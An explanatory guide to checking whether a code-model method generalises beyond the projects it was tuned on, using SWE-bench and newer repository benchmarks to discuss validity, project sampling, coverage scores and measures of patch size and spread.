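# How to test whether a code-model method generalises beyond the projects it was developed on

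## What a code benchmark measures and what it means to generalise

A code benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way of judging the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models that write and edit code, and to check whether a change in how a model works makes it better at coding. Older benchmarks such as HumanEval consist of small, self-contained problems in which the prompt describes one function and the model writes it. In a repository benchmark, the model gets a software project's entire codebase, with its history and tests, and has to change it correctly.

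People who build a method for code models, such as a prompt, tool, agent design or training recipe, usually develop it on tasks from a few projects and then report that it improves coding in general. A method generalises if the improvement also appears on projects that played no part in building it, and one good benchmark result doesn't settle whether it does.

### How SWE-bench turns a merged change into a task

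*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later repository benchmarks follow. It started with about 93,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project, from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. It kept those that maintainers had merged into the project, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request), and that changed the project's tests, which left 11,407 candidates.

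The codebase for each task is the project as it stood just before the change. The request is the text of the issue, plus any comments made before the developer's first commit, since later comments might give the solution away. The change's edits to test files become part of the grading, and the rest becomes the gold patch, the reference solution that the model never sees.

For each candidate pull request, the researchers installed the old codebase, added the new tests, and ran them before and after applying the gold patch. They kept a candidate only if the installation worked and at least one test switched from failing to passing. About one pull request in forty met these conditions, 2,294 in all.

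OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a SWE-bench task from sympy, a computer algebra system. The issue describes a crash when the function `kernS` is given the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The developers' fix came with a test that makes the same call and checks for the right expression. This is a fail-to-pass test because it fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' change, and they catch a model that fixes one thing by breaking another. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

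To score an answer, the evaluation harness (the infrastructure that sets up tasks, launches agents and runs the tests) checks out the old commit, installs the project, adds the developers' tests, applies the model's patch and runs the tests. The task counts as resolved only if every test of both kinds passes, with no partial credit. A test missing from the log counts as a failure, and a patch scores zero if it won't apply even after an automatic attempt to repair its formatting. The resolved rate is the share of tasks resolved.

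### What is in SWE-bench Verified

Many of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers on each task. It dropped any task in which at least one reviewer found a severe problem, which removed 68.3% of those reviewed. To make SWE-bench Verified, it took as many of the remaining long tasks as it could and chose others at random to reach 500. *SWE-ABS (2026)* lists these 500 tasks by project, and the counts for the full benchmark come from Jimenez and colleagues.

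| Project | What it is | Tasks in full SWE-bench | Tasks in Verified | Share of Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | web framework | 850 | 231 | 46.2% |
| sympy | computer algebra | 386 | 75 | 15.0% |
| sphinx | documentation generator | 187 | 44 | 8.8% |
| matplotlib | plotting | 184 | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn | machine learning | 229 | 32 | 6.4% |
| astropy | astronomy | 95 | 22 | 4.4% |
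| xarray | labelled arrays | 110 | 22 | 4.4% |
| pytest | testing framework | 119 | 19 | 3.8% |
| pylint | code analyser | 57 | 10 | 2.0% |
| requests | HTTP library | 44 | 8 | 1.6% |
| seaborn | statistical plots | 22 | 2 | 0.4% |
| flask | small web framework | 11 | 1 | 0.2% |

Django makes up nearly half of the benchmark as a result of filtering, not by design. Django and matplotlib each started with between 16,000 and 17,000 pull requests, but Django ended up with 850 tasks and matplotlib with 184, because many more of Django's pull requests linked an issue, changed the tests and then ran cleanly. The benchmark's make-up therefore partly reflects how tidily each project keeps its records.

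The tasks are also mostly small bug fixes. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, report that 87% are bug fixes and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which attaches machine-checked proofs to the same 500 tasks, needed to model only 1.4 functions per task on average.

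The benchmark is now outdated. The best score in September 2026 was 97.0%, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, which has since been archived. OpenAI had stopped reporting Verified scores that February, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to faulty tests and models' exposure to the tasks in training. The benchmark is still a good worked example because its contents are well documented and many published methods were developed on it.

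### Model, method, scaffold and harness

Suppose a team writes a step that helps a model find the code it has to edit. The step starts from the functions named in the issue and follows the call graph, a map of which functions call which, to produce a short list of likely places. The team tunes the step on SWE-bench Verified, where it raises the number of tasks their model resolves from 200 to 230 out of 500.

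Finding the right code is a large part of the difficulty. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files the developers had edited, instead of the files a text search returned, its resolved rate rose from 1.96% to 4.8%.

In this example, the model is the trained network, and the method is the call-graph step, which the team claims is valuable. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a control loop. The evaluation harness is separate from all three. Many leaderboards, including Vals AI's, call the scaffold the "harness", so the two are easy to confuse.

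A scaffold can change a score as much as a method does. On the Vals AI leaderboard, GPT 5.5 resolves 82.6% of tasks inside mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and 76.4% inside OpenAI's own Codex. The difference is 31 tasks, about as many as the call-graph step gains. The Codex runs also cost half as much and finished in a quarter of the time, so the scaffold may not be the whole explanation. The official SWE-bench site keeps a separate command-line-only listing for comparing models, because its main leaderboard mixes simple agent loops with systems that make several attempts and review them.

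Scores can change even when the scaffold is fixed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* distinguishes the prompt, the scaffold and tools, the choice of tasks, the token limits and the environment the tasks run in. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and limits in February 2026, models scored significantly higher. If a team took its 200 from someone else's published run and its 230 from its own, the difference would combine the effects of all these factors.

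### Score, ranking and gain

People who ask whether a result "holds up" on other projects may mean any of several results. The absolute score, 46% with the call-graph step, is the least likely to carry over, because it depends on how hard the new tasks are. Absolute scores vary between projects even within SWE-bench. In the early runs by Jimenez and colleagues, Claude 2 resolved 15.9% of the tasks from requests, 6.2% from Django and 1.9% from sympy.

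A ranking of systems should be more stable across projects than their scores, since both systems face the same tasks, but it can flip too. On Django, Claude 2 solved 6.2% of tasks and SWE-Llama 13b, which the researchers had trained themselves, solved 5.2%. On sympy, Claude 2 solved 1.9% and SWE-Llama 13b solved 3.0%. The gaps are roughly eight tasks on Django and four on sympy, so chance could account for either. Still, anyone who had looked only at Django would have picked Claude 2, which did worse on sympy.

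The gain is the resolved rate with the method minus the resolved rate without it, on the same tasks and with the same model:

(230 − 200) / 500 = 0.06, or 6.0 percentage points.

This gain is what the team is claiming when it says that its step helps, and it is the main concern from here on. The gain can hold even when the score drops sharply. If a harder set of projects gave 22% without the step and 28% with it, the score would be low but the gain would be intact. A high score can also come with no gain, as when the model reaches 70% both with and without the step. So a report that an agent "also scores 55%" on a second benchmark is no evidence about the gain unless somebody also ran the agent there without the method.

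The gain of 30 tasks is a net figure. With the added step, the model might have solved 45 new tasks and failed 15 that it used to solve. No method could add 30 tasks to a model that already resolves 97% of Verified, because only 15 remain unsolved. A starting point of 40% implies a weak model by late-2026 standards, and whether the step would help a strong one is a separate question about generalising.

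### Internal, construct and external validity

A gain of 6.0 points can mislead in quite different ways, and methodologists have names for them.

Internal validity is whether the method caused the difference. Every SWE-bench task comes from a public project whose later history contains the fix, so Epoch AI deletes all git history after the issue and cuts off network access. Suppose the team ran its baseline in containers like that, but built the call graph from a full copy of the repository and left the copy where the model could reach it. Running `git log --all` there would list the commit that fixed the bug. The model would solve some of the 30 extra tasks by reading the fix, so the method would have a smaller gain to generalise, or perhaps none.

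A score has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. In one pylint task, the issue is a request for type hints to appear in generated diagrams. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. As OpenAI points out, a model can solve the problem properly but fail on the import because it gave its function a different name. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to filter out tasks like this but missed this one. A method that made the model more likely to guess the name would raise the resolved rate without making the model better at fixing issues.

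Construct validity also concerns how a score is labelled. Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined nine current benchmarks in *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*. Of the eight they could classify, seven report the share of tasks passed, yet the abilities they are meant to measure include "software engineering capability", which should also cover design, review and maintenance. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what a score shows and what is claimed from it a "meaning gap". For the call-graph step, the defensible label is something like "resolving small, well-described issues in Python projects".

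External validity is how far a result holds for projects, tasks, languages, models or times that nobody studied. Suppose the comparison was clean and the tests were fair, and somebody now tries the step on a project that dispatches its work like this:

```python
HANDLERS[event.kind](event)
```

Which function runs here depends on a value that exists only at runtime. A simple call graph built from the source text has no link from this line to the handler that contains the bug, so the step sends the model elsewhere. The gain on the original projects was real, but it doesn't hold here. Brand and Denain raise the general concern that a benchmark with only twelve codebases, heavily weighted towards one of them, has limited external validity.

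### What 230 out of 500 shows about a thirteenth project

The team tuned its step on Verified, so all twelve projects are development projects, meaning that their tasks or results influenced how the team built the method. The team has shown that one version of the step, which it chose after seeing these tasks, helped one model in one scaffold resolve 30 more of them.

A rise from 200 to 230 solved tasks could come about in different ways. The step might add about 6 percentage points everywhere, which would be roughly 14 extra tasks in Django and 16 in the other projects, or it might add 13 points in Django and nothing elsewhere. A breakdown by project would show whether Django supplied the whole gain, but not whether the team had fitted the step to the conventions of these particular codebases by trying one version after another on the same tasks. If so, all twelve projects could show a gain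 while a thirteenth showed none.

The method could also make the model perform worse on the thirteenth project. If that codebase is full of lookups like the one above, the method may list the wrong places to edit with high confidence, causing the model to fail tasks that it would have solved by searching for itself.

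## Stating the claim and choosing the projects

The team with the call-graph step can't pick fair test projects until it has written down its claim. "The step improves issue resolution" doesn't specify whether a Rust compiler, a small personal script or a bank's payment system would count as a test. If the team decides this after seeing the results, it can exclude every project where the step failed.

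### What the claim has to name

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, describe every experiment by its units, treatments, outcomes and settings, a scheme adapted from Lee Cronbach. For the call-graph step, a unit is a task inside a project, the treatment is one version of the step with its options fixed, and the outcome is the resolved rate. The setting includes the scaffold, the token limits and the environment the tasks run in. The model can go under units or settings, as long as the claim names it. All four can change over time, so the claim also needs to state the period it covers.

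The team's claim might then read:

> Version 3 of the call-graph step raises our model's resolved rate in mini-SWE-agent on tasks from open-source Python projects that have an issue tracker and a working test suite. The claim covers tasks from issues closed between January 2025 and September 2026, in projects where the static call graph finds a target for at least 70% of calls.

This claim is only about the direction of the gain. A claim that the gain is about 6 points is harder to generalise to new projects, because everything that affects its size would have to stay roughly the same. Knowing the direction is often enough to choose between two free tools. If the step uses extra tokens on every task, the size matters too, since a gain of half a point may not justify the cost.

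Generalising can mean going from a narrow case to a broad one, from a broad case to a narrow one, or between cases of similar breadth. Shadish and colleagues illustrate the last kind with a preschool programme that worked for poor African American children in Memphis, asking whether it would work for poor Hispanic children in Dallas. Their example of going from broad to narrow is a parent who reads that one type of school does better on average and wants to know about one child. A company with a single large codebase is in a similar position to the parent. An average gain over fifty projects is relevant, but the company also needs to know which of those projects resemble its own.

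### What the method needs from a project

The last sentence of the written claim, about the call graph, needs the most thought. Most causes produce their effect only under certain conditions. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a lit match, which starts a forest fire only if there are dry leaves, oxygen and no rain. Their example from research is Endostatin, a cancer drug that shrank tumours in one Boston laboratory. Other laboratories couldn't reproduce the effect, even with samples of the drug shipped from Boston, until their scientists travelled there and learned how to store, handle and inject it. The original team hadn't known which details mattered.

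For the call-graph step to work, a program must be able to compute the graph from the source text alone, the issue must name at least one function to start from, and the bug must lie within a few calls of that function. If half the project is compiled C code behind a thin Python layer, a Python call graph stops where the C code begins. On a very large codebase, the graph may take too long to build or return too many candidates.

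The team can check several of these conditions without running a model. For the 70% condition, it runs the static analysis on a project and counts the calls for which the analysis finds a target. A line such as `HANDLERS[event.kind](event)` counts as a miss. This measurement uses only the source code, so the team can make it for every candidate project before any results exist, and nobody can adjust it later to explain away a failure.

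It also helps to include some projects below the threshold. If the step works just as well at 40% as at 90%, the team has misunderstood why its method works, and the condition shouldn't be in the claim.

### A ladder of claims

The same result can support claims of very different scope. The table lists these claims from narrowest to broadest, with the minimum evidence needed to make each one reasonable.

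| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| New tasks in the same projects | Tasks from the development projects that the team never used, with the gain shown separately for Django and the rest |
| New projects of the same kind | Several test projects that pass the same filters as the development projects, with a gain for each |
| One new kind of project, such as Python web applications | Several projects of that kind, whatever the results elsewhere |
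| Any Python project that meets the written condition | A random or stratified draw from a list of such projects, small and untidy ones included, plus some projects that fail the condition |
| The same in several languages | The evidence for Python, repeated in each language |
| Any project | More than any sample can supply: a good reason why no property of a project could matter |

How many projects "several" means depends on how much the gain varies between them.

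Even the most modest claim takes some work to support. Full SWE-bench has 1,794 tasks outside Verified, all from the same twelve projects, but few of them have passed review. OpenAI's reviewers rejected about 1,160 as faulty, passed about 39 that didn't make the final 500, and never looked at the other 595. The team would do better to collect newer issues from the same projects.

People who claim that a method works on any project usually argue that its effect is the same everywhere, so any sample will do. Baltes and Ralph (2020), in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research*, call this the appeal to universality. They illustrate it with Fitts's law, which predicts how long a person takes to point at a target from its size and distance. The argument might hold for something as basic as arm movement, but it doesn't hold for a search step that depends on how programmers write function calls.

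### The sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list from which a researcher draws a sample, such as a phone book for a pollster. Baltes and Ralph point out that no similar list exists for software projects, either worldwide or for one country or language. Researchers instead use partial lists, such as GitHub Archive (a public log of GitHub activity) or the projects that some website tracks.

A sample supports claims only about the list it was drawn from, and a larger sample doesn't change that. Baltes and Ralph imagine researchers who want to describe all software projects in Brazil but have a list of only public-sector ones. If public-sector projects tend to be larger, a random sample of any size from that list will make Brazilian projects look larger than they are. Similarly, a team that samples from GitHub can make a claim about public GitHub projects, but the sample doesn't show whether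 the claim also holds inside companies.

Baltes and Ralph recommend describing the whole selection as a procedure that somebody else could repeat, with a note on how each step could bias the result. Describing it only as a population, frame and sample can be ambiguous. In their example, a study of documents in open-source projects passes through seven nested sets, and it is unclear which one is the frame.

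*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software* (2026) samples from a defined population, engineered software projects that moved to coding agents partway through their history. The researchers started from a dataset that detects agent use through 196 heuristics, such as traces in configuration files and commit authorship. They kept the 912 long-lived projects in Java and Python, then drew 50 at random, stratified by language. From this description, readers can tell which projects the 50 represent and that young projects were excluded.

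### What each filter removes

Most of the selection happens in the filters. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of tasks for training coding agents, reports the numbers.

The researchers first filtered projects by popularity. For major languages such as Python, Java and Go, they required at least 25 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 15 closed issues. This kept about 20% of the projects but roughly 80% of the tasks, which saved a great deal of work because each project needs its own installation procedure. Nearly all the excluded projects were small or little known. For less common languages, the researchers lowered the minimums to 10 stars and one closed issue to avoid losing most of an already small pool.

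Badertdinov and colleagues kept only projects with permissive licences, which let anyone reuse the code with few conditions. SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, takes its public tasks only from projects with copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require derived software to carry the same licence. Two benchmarks that both use open-source projects can therefore have no projects in common.

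If a benchmark only includes changes that come with tests, as SWE-bench does, it leaves out projects whose maintainers don't write tests, as well as untested changes in other projects. An agent has the least help in projects without tests, because it has no existing tests to run to check its work.

**A working build.** An agent tried to install each project and run its full test suite. The researchers then ran every candidate task three times and dropped those whose test results changed between runs. Projects that need special hardware, a paid service or a live network connection are likely to fail these checks.

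**Clear requests.** Three language models judged each issue, and a task survived only if all three found it specific enough to implement.

The popularity, licence and test filters left about 21,000 projects with 580,000 candidate tasks. The later steps cut this to 3,617 projects (17%) and 32,079 tasks (under 6%).

Losing some of these projects may make the call-graph step look better than it is. A static analyser often has to find a project's dependencies before it can follow calls into them, so a project that won't build may also have a poor call graph. The team can check this by comparing the share of calls with a known target in the kept and discarded projects, since computing it needs only source code. If the median is 80% among the kept projects and 50% among the discarded ones, the filters have favoured projects that suit the method, and the claim should cover only projects that pass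 them.

### Caps and strata

Once the list is clean, the team needs to cap the number of tasks per project so that no project dominates. Verified has no cap. A cap of 50 would remove tasks only from Django and sympy, shrinking the benchmark from 500 tasks to 294 and reducing Django's share from 46% to 17%. Losing 206 tasks would make the overall result less precise, though the extra Django tasks were mostly adding precision about Django. For projects over the cap, the team should choose which tasks to keep at random before running anything.

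SWE-bench Multilingual, a newer member of the same benchmark family, spreads 300 tasks over 42 projects, about seven each.

A cap controls how much each project counts, while strata control which kinds of project are included. The researcher divides the list of projects into groups and draws from each one. Baltes and Ralph sampled papers this way, taking five from each of four software engineering venues for each of six years, 120 in all. Their sample deliberately differs from the population, because a venue that publishes few papers contributes as many as one that publishes hundreds.

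The strata should be properties that could plausibly change the gain:

- **Domain.** *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites evidence that models which are strong at general code generation aren't consistently strong in each application domain.
- **Size.** This matters especially for a method that finds code. The makers of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a suite of coding and office tasks, report that the difficulty of its coding tasks comes mainly from finding where to edit, and that it grows with the size of the codebase. If so, the call-graph step might help more on large projects, or drown in candidates there.
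- **Age.** Old projects carry layers of conventions and deprecated code. A young one may have type annotations throughout, which make calls easier to trace.

Each extra stratification variable multiplies the number of groups. Four domains and two size classes make eight groups, and three projects in each makes 24 in total. Splitting the groups into old and young projects as well doubles that to 48. A team that can test only 24 might stratify by domain and size, then check afterwards that the sample includes both old and young projects.

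A benchmark can cover several domains and still take most of its tasks from a few of them. The 100 tasks of *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long changes to large systems, come from 29 projects in five domains. Every project has over 50,000 lines of code and has been on GitHub for at least three years. Compilers supply 48 of the tasks, while databases and web frameworks supply three each. Running the call-graph step on this benchmark would therefore show a fair amount about compilers but almost nothing about databases.

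### Random, stratified, purposive or diverse

Baltes and Ralph also counted the ways software engineering researchers choose what to study. Across 204 sampling steps in the papers they reviewed, 73% were purposive, meaning that the researchers picked items by judgement, and 11% were convenience samples. Only 17 steps used random selection, and 11 of those drew from a group that was not itself randomly chosen. Researchers most often justified a sample by saying that its contents were "real".

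Random selection may not be the best way to choose projects for a test with only a dozen or so. Suppose one project in five relies heavily on runtime lookups, which make the call graph unreliable. A random draw of ten projects has a 0.8^10 chance, about 11%, of including none of them, so the team could sample correctly and still never test the case that matters most. Random selection is more useful with larger samples, where it lets the team estimate the average gain across all the projects on the list.

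Stratified selection can ensure that the sample covers any property the team thought of in advance, for example by requiring three projects with heavy runtime dispatch. Coverage of other properties still depends on chance, so the projects within each group should be drawn at random.

Purposive selection means choosing projects for a reason. It suits a test designed to break the method, for which the team might pick a plugin system, a web application and a library wrapped around C code. Success on such difficult projects is good evidence that the method is robust, though the average gain across them has no clear meaning. Because the person choosing may also want the method to work, it is safer to have somebody outside the team choose the projects.

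Diversity-maximising selection, which Baltes and Ralph call heterogeneity sampling, aims for projects as unlike each other as possible. They say such a sample is good evidence about a relationship, such as whether the step tends to help, because it is unlikely to have missed a large group where the relationship fails. It is poor evidence for a specific figure like 6 points, because the groups in the sample don't have the same proportions as in the population.

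### The coverage score

*Diversity in Software Engineering Research* (Nagappan, Zimmermann and Bird, 2013) introduced a numerical measure of how diverse a sample of projects is. The researcher first lists the universe of projects that the claim is about, then the dimensions that could affect the result, such as language, lines of code or number of contributors.

Two projects are similar if they match on every dimension. For a category such as language, the values must be identical. For a number, they must be within half a unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale:

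|log10(a) − log10(b)| ≤ 0.5

In practice, neither value can be more than about 3.16 times the other. The coverage of a sample is the share of the universe that is similar to at least one project in it:

coverage = (projects similar to at least one sampled project) / (all projects in the universe)

Take an invented universe of 20 Python projects, with domain and size as the two dimensions.

| Domain | Sizes, in thousands of lines |
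|---|---|
| Libraries | 5, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 60 |
| Scientific packages | 100, 150, 200, 300 |
| Web applications | 40, 50, 70, 80, 100 |
| Command-line tools | 1, 2, 3 |

The team has tested its step on the 15,000-line library and the 150,000-line scientific package. The library covers seven projects: every library except the largest, which is four times its size. The scientific package covers all four scientific packages. Together they cover 11 of the 20 projects, or 55%.

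Now suppose the team adds five more libraries, those with 10, 12, 20, 25 and 30 thousand lines. The only newly covered project is the 60,000-line library, and coverage rises to 60%. If the team instead adds only the 70,000-line web application as its third project, all five web applications are covered and coverage rises to 80%, a gain five times as large.

Nagappan and colleagues also give a procedure for choosing which projects to add. At each step, it adds the project that covers the most projects still uncovered. Here it would pick a web application first, then a command-line tool, bringing coverage to 95%, and finally a larger library, bringing it to 100%.

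When the score was applied to 20,028 active open-source projects using seven dimensions, the best 50 projects covered only 15.3% of the set, and covering half took 392. The 207 projects that could be matched from two years of papers at two leading conferences covered over 91% on each dimension taken singly, but only 9.15% when a match was required on all seven at once. Seven of the first nine projects that the procedure picked were Ruby or Python projects with fewer than 2,000 lines, roughly the sort that a popularity filter removes.

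A result with a low coverage score can still be useful. One of their examples, a method by Zhou and colleagues that uses bug reports to find the code to fix, is close to the call-graph step. The evaluation used four projects and had a coverage of 0.0028. All four were tools or libraries for developers, so the people reporting bugs were probably programmers who knew the right vocabulary. The useful next test is on software whose users aren't programmers. The team with the call-graph step could run the same kind of test, since its method also starts from names in the issue.

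The score depends heavily on which dimensions the researcher chooses. If the team in the invented example drops domain and keeps only size, the original two projects cover 85% of the universe instead of 55%, with no new testing. Nagappan and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report the universe, the dimensions and the similarity rules with every score, and warn against choosing these opportunistically. The method also assumes that similar projects give similar results. Two web applications of the same size can dispatch calls in completely different ways, so the dimensions for this step should include the share of calls with a known target.

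The blog Shape of Code objects to the paper's use of the word "representative". In statistics, if 40% of a population has some property, about 40% of a representative sample should have it too. A sample chosen for coverage may not match the population's proportions, so its plain average can mislead. Suppose the team tests one project of each kind and finds gains of 8 points for the library, 6 for the scientific package, −2 for the web application and 0 for the command-line tool. The plain average is 3 points. Weighting each gain by the number of projects of that kind gives (8×8 + 4×6 − 5×2 + 3×0) / 20 = 3.9 points. Both averages hide the loss on the web application, so the team should report the four gains too.

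### How existing benchmarks chose their projects

Many teams will use an existing benchmark instead of building their own sample of projects. *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, by the Google engineer Satish Chandra in Communications of the ACM, lists questions to ask about a benchmark. The first is whether it represents the complexity and diversity of the work that people want AI to help with, which depends mostly on how its makers chose the projects.

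| Benchmark | Source of projects | Projects | Kinds of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Popular Python projects | 12 | Libraries, frameworks and developer tools |
| SWE-bench Pro | Copyleft projects and private startup code | 41 | Consumer applications, business platforms, developer tools |
| AInsteinBench | Standard codebases in six scientific fields | 6 | Scientific computing |
| LoLBench | Large, long-maintained systems | 29 | Five domains, with nearly half the tasks from compilers |
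| CrossSWE | Projects that changed together | 165 | 20 domains |

Jimenez and colleagues chose popular projects for SWE-bench, which gave them plenty of usable history but a narrow range of software. Raykar (2025) points out that the benchmark contains no web applications. It includes Django, but Django is a framework for building web applications, which is a different kind of software from a shop or booking system built with it.

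*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was partly a response to this. The team looked for actively maintained projects across several domains and took at most 100 tasks from each. They required at least 10 changed lines per task to exclude trivial edits, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two. Engineers built each environment by hand, and reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

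The benchmark has three parts. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 copyleft projects, and anyone can run it. The held-out part has 858 tasks from 12 other projects, chosen to mirror the public ones. Scale AI keeps it private to check later for overfitting to the public part. The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 codebases bought from startups. Scale AI publishes results on this part, which are much lower than on the public part, but doesn't release the code. The commercial part averages about 15 tasks per codebase, so the stated range of 50 to 100 tasks per project can't apply to it.

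The copyleft rule is meant to keep the tasks out of training data, on the theory that AI companies avoid copyleft code for legal reasons. But companies that sell closed software often avoid building on copyleft libraries, so a benchmark made only of copyleft projects may miss much of the code that commercial developers work with. The startup code partly makes up for this. For the call-graph team, the public part is a reasonable first test on new projects, but if the method's gain changes there, the cause could be the larger edits as much as the new codebases.

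A benchmark can also cover a single domain in depth. *AInsteinBench* (2025) argues that one scientific project in SWE-bench, astropy, does not represent scientific software. That count is a little harsh, since sympy, scikit-learn and xarray are also tools for scientists, and with astropy they supply 151 of Verified's 500 tasks. Still, the six projects in AInsteinBench, which include PySCF for quantum chemistry and the Einstein Toolkit for simulating relativity, are quite different from any of these. They were selected purposively on four criteria: each project is a standard in its field, adds breadth, has active maintainers, and has tests that run at fixed commits. Several of the codebases put a Python front end on fast C, C++ or Fortran code. A Python call graph ends at that boundary, so these codebases would be good for testing whether the step fails where its written claim predicts.

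*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has the widest spread of domains, and its tasks are built from changes that span more than one project. The researchers searched GitHub histories from January 2025 to September 2026 for changes that mention other codebases, and screened the candidates by hand. In one task, the login proxy oauth2-proxy wrongly merges several cookies into one header, and the fix also requires a change to Higress, a separate project that passes the cookies on. To confirm that every project's change is necessary, the researchers ran the tests on each combination of old and fixed code, and kept a task only if the tests passed with all the fixes and failed with any one missing.

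CrossSWE has 171 tasks from 165 projects in 20 domains and 13 languages, so no project dominates. But its search finds projects through their links to other projects, much like snowball sampling, where researchers find new participants through existing ones. Baltes and Ralph warn that this biases a sample towards the well connected. The search would probably miss an in-house application that nothing else depends on. The tasks are also unusual, since more than half of the reference solutions change over ten files. A call graph built for one codebase has no links into the next, so if the call-graph step fails on CrossSWE, the team will have trouble telling whether the new domains or the cross-project tasks caused the failure.

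Newer benchmarks can also contain old projects. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* takes 34 of its 80 coding tasks from real project histories, and the examples it lists include Django, Flask and pytest. All three are among the twelve projects the team tuned its step on, so they don't count as new projects for this test, however recent the tasks are.

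## Comparing a benchmark's tasks with the work the claim is about

A team can choose thirty varied projects and still test its method on one narrow kind of task. If every task is a small bug fix, the results are weak evidence about the method's value to a developer who mostly adds features that touch ten files. So the team also has to compare the tasks with the work its claim covers.

### How many files does each task change?

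The number of files in the gold patch is the easiest property to check. The blog post *SWE-Bench Verified ⊊ real-world SWE tasks* (2024) reports this number for SWE-bench Verified, the full SWE-bench, and a larger set that Jimenez and colleagues collected for training models.

| Collection | Tasks counted | One file | Two or more files |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 85.8% | 14.2% |
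| Full SWE-bench | 2,294 | 75.1% | 24.9% |
| SWE-bench training set | 17,660 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

The first two collections come from the same twelve projects, so the fall from 25% to 14% must result from how OpenAI reviewed and selected tasks. The training set comes from other projects and includes changes without tests, and half of its tasks involve editing several files.

SWE-bench Pro has much larger changes. In the tasks that *SWE-Proof* takes from three of its projects, the average gold patch changes 145.5 lines in 3.4 files, against 14.3 lines in 1.25 files for Verified. The behaviour to get right doesn't grow in proportion. To specify what the tests check, *SWE-Proof* had to model 1.22 functions per task for Pro, slightly fewer than for Verified, because much of a large patch consists of routine updates where other code calls the changed function.

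### The Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile

The number of files edited leaves out much about a change. A five-line edit to a function that forty modules depend on and a five-line edit to a rarely used script both count as one file. In *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, Radin Shayanfar, Keheliya Gallaba and Ahmed Hassan propose a fuller profile with seven indicators, grouped under spread (where the edits fall), novelty (how much the patch adds compared with what it removes) and centrality (how connected, busy and complex the affected code is).

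Take an invented patch to an online shop:

| File | Lines added | Lines removed |
|---|---|---|
| `shop/orders/views.py` | 7 | 3 |
| `shop/orders/forms.py` | 4 | 1 |
| `shop/common/money.py` | 4 | 1 |

**Normalised entropy** measures how evenly the edits are divided among the files:

H = −(1 / log2 n) × Σ p_k log2 p_k

Here n is the number of files and p_k is file k's share of the changed lines. The shares are 10/20 = 0.5, 5/20 = 0.25 and 5/20 = 0.25. With the minus sign applied, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, and dividing by log2 3 (about 1.585) gives 0.95. If one file had 18 of the 20 lines and the other two had one each, the score would be 0.36. A single-file patch scores 0 by definition. Two evenly edited files and ten evenly edited files both score 1, so the score is only useful alongside the file count.

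**Radius** is the share of the project's directories that lie on the path to a changed file. For the patch, these are `shop`, `shop/orders` and `shop/common`, so in a project with 60 directories the radius is 3/60 = 0.05.

**Novelty** is the share of changed lines that are additions:

novelty = added / (added + removed) = 15 / 20 = 0.75

A patch scores 1 if it only adds code and 0 if it only deletes code. The score's name is a little misleading, because an added comment counts as much as an added algorithm.

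Computing the four centrality indicators requires the rest of the codebase. Suppose the shop's modules import each other 800 times in total, and the patch edits functions in all three files.

| Indicator | Definition | Invented patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-in | Share of the project's internal imports that point to the affected modules | 40 of 800 = 0.05 |
| Fan-out | Share of those imports that the affected modules make | 16 of 800 = 0.02 |
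| Churn | Share of commits in the previous 180 days that touched any of the patch's files | 24 of 200 = 0.12 |
| Mass | Affected functions' share of the project's total "mass", a measure combining a function's length with how much it branches | 90 of 6,000 = 0.015 |

Fan-in may be the most interesting of these for the call-graph step. If 37 of the 40 incoming imports point to `money.py`, a bug there can show up almost anywhere in the shop, and a search that starts from the function named in the issue has many paths to follow.

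Radius, fan-in, fan-out and mass are all shares of the whole project, so they depend on its size. The same three-file patch in a project with 600 directories would have a radius of 0.005. When two benchmarks differ on these indicators, part of the difference may be because one uses bigger codebases.

### Same label, different work

Shayanfar and colleagues computed the profile for 2,487 tasks from five benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) and SWE-Gym Lite (230) are mostly bug fixes. FEA-Bench (1,401), FeatBench (156) and FeatureBench (200) are mostly new features. The researchers also ran six agent configurations (three Claude models in Claude Code and three Qwen models in Qwen Code) on every task, for 14,922 runs in all.

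To compare the benchmarks, they reduced the profile to one number per axis. They kept novelty unchanged, averaged the four centrality indicators on a logarithmic scale, and measured spread by the logarithm of the radius alone, leaving out entropy because it is zero for every single-file patch. They then used a statistical procedure to sort the benchmarks into groups, separating them only where the difference was significant and at least 0.2 standard deviations.

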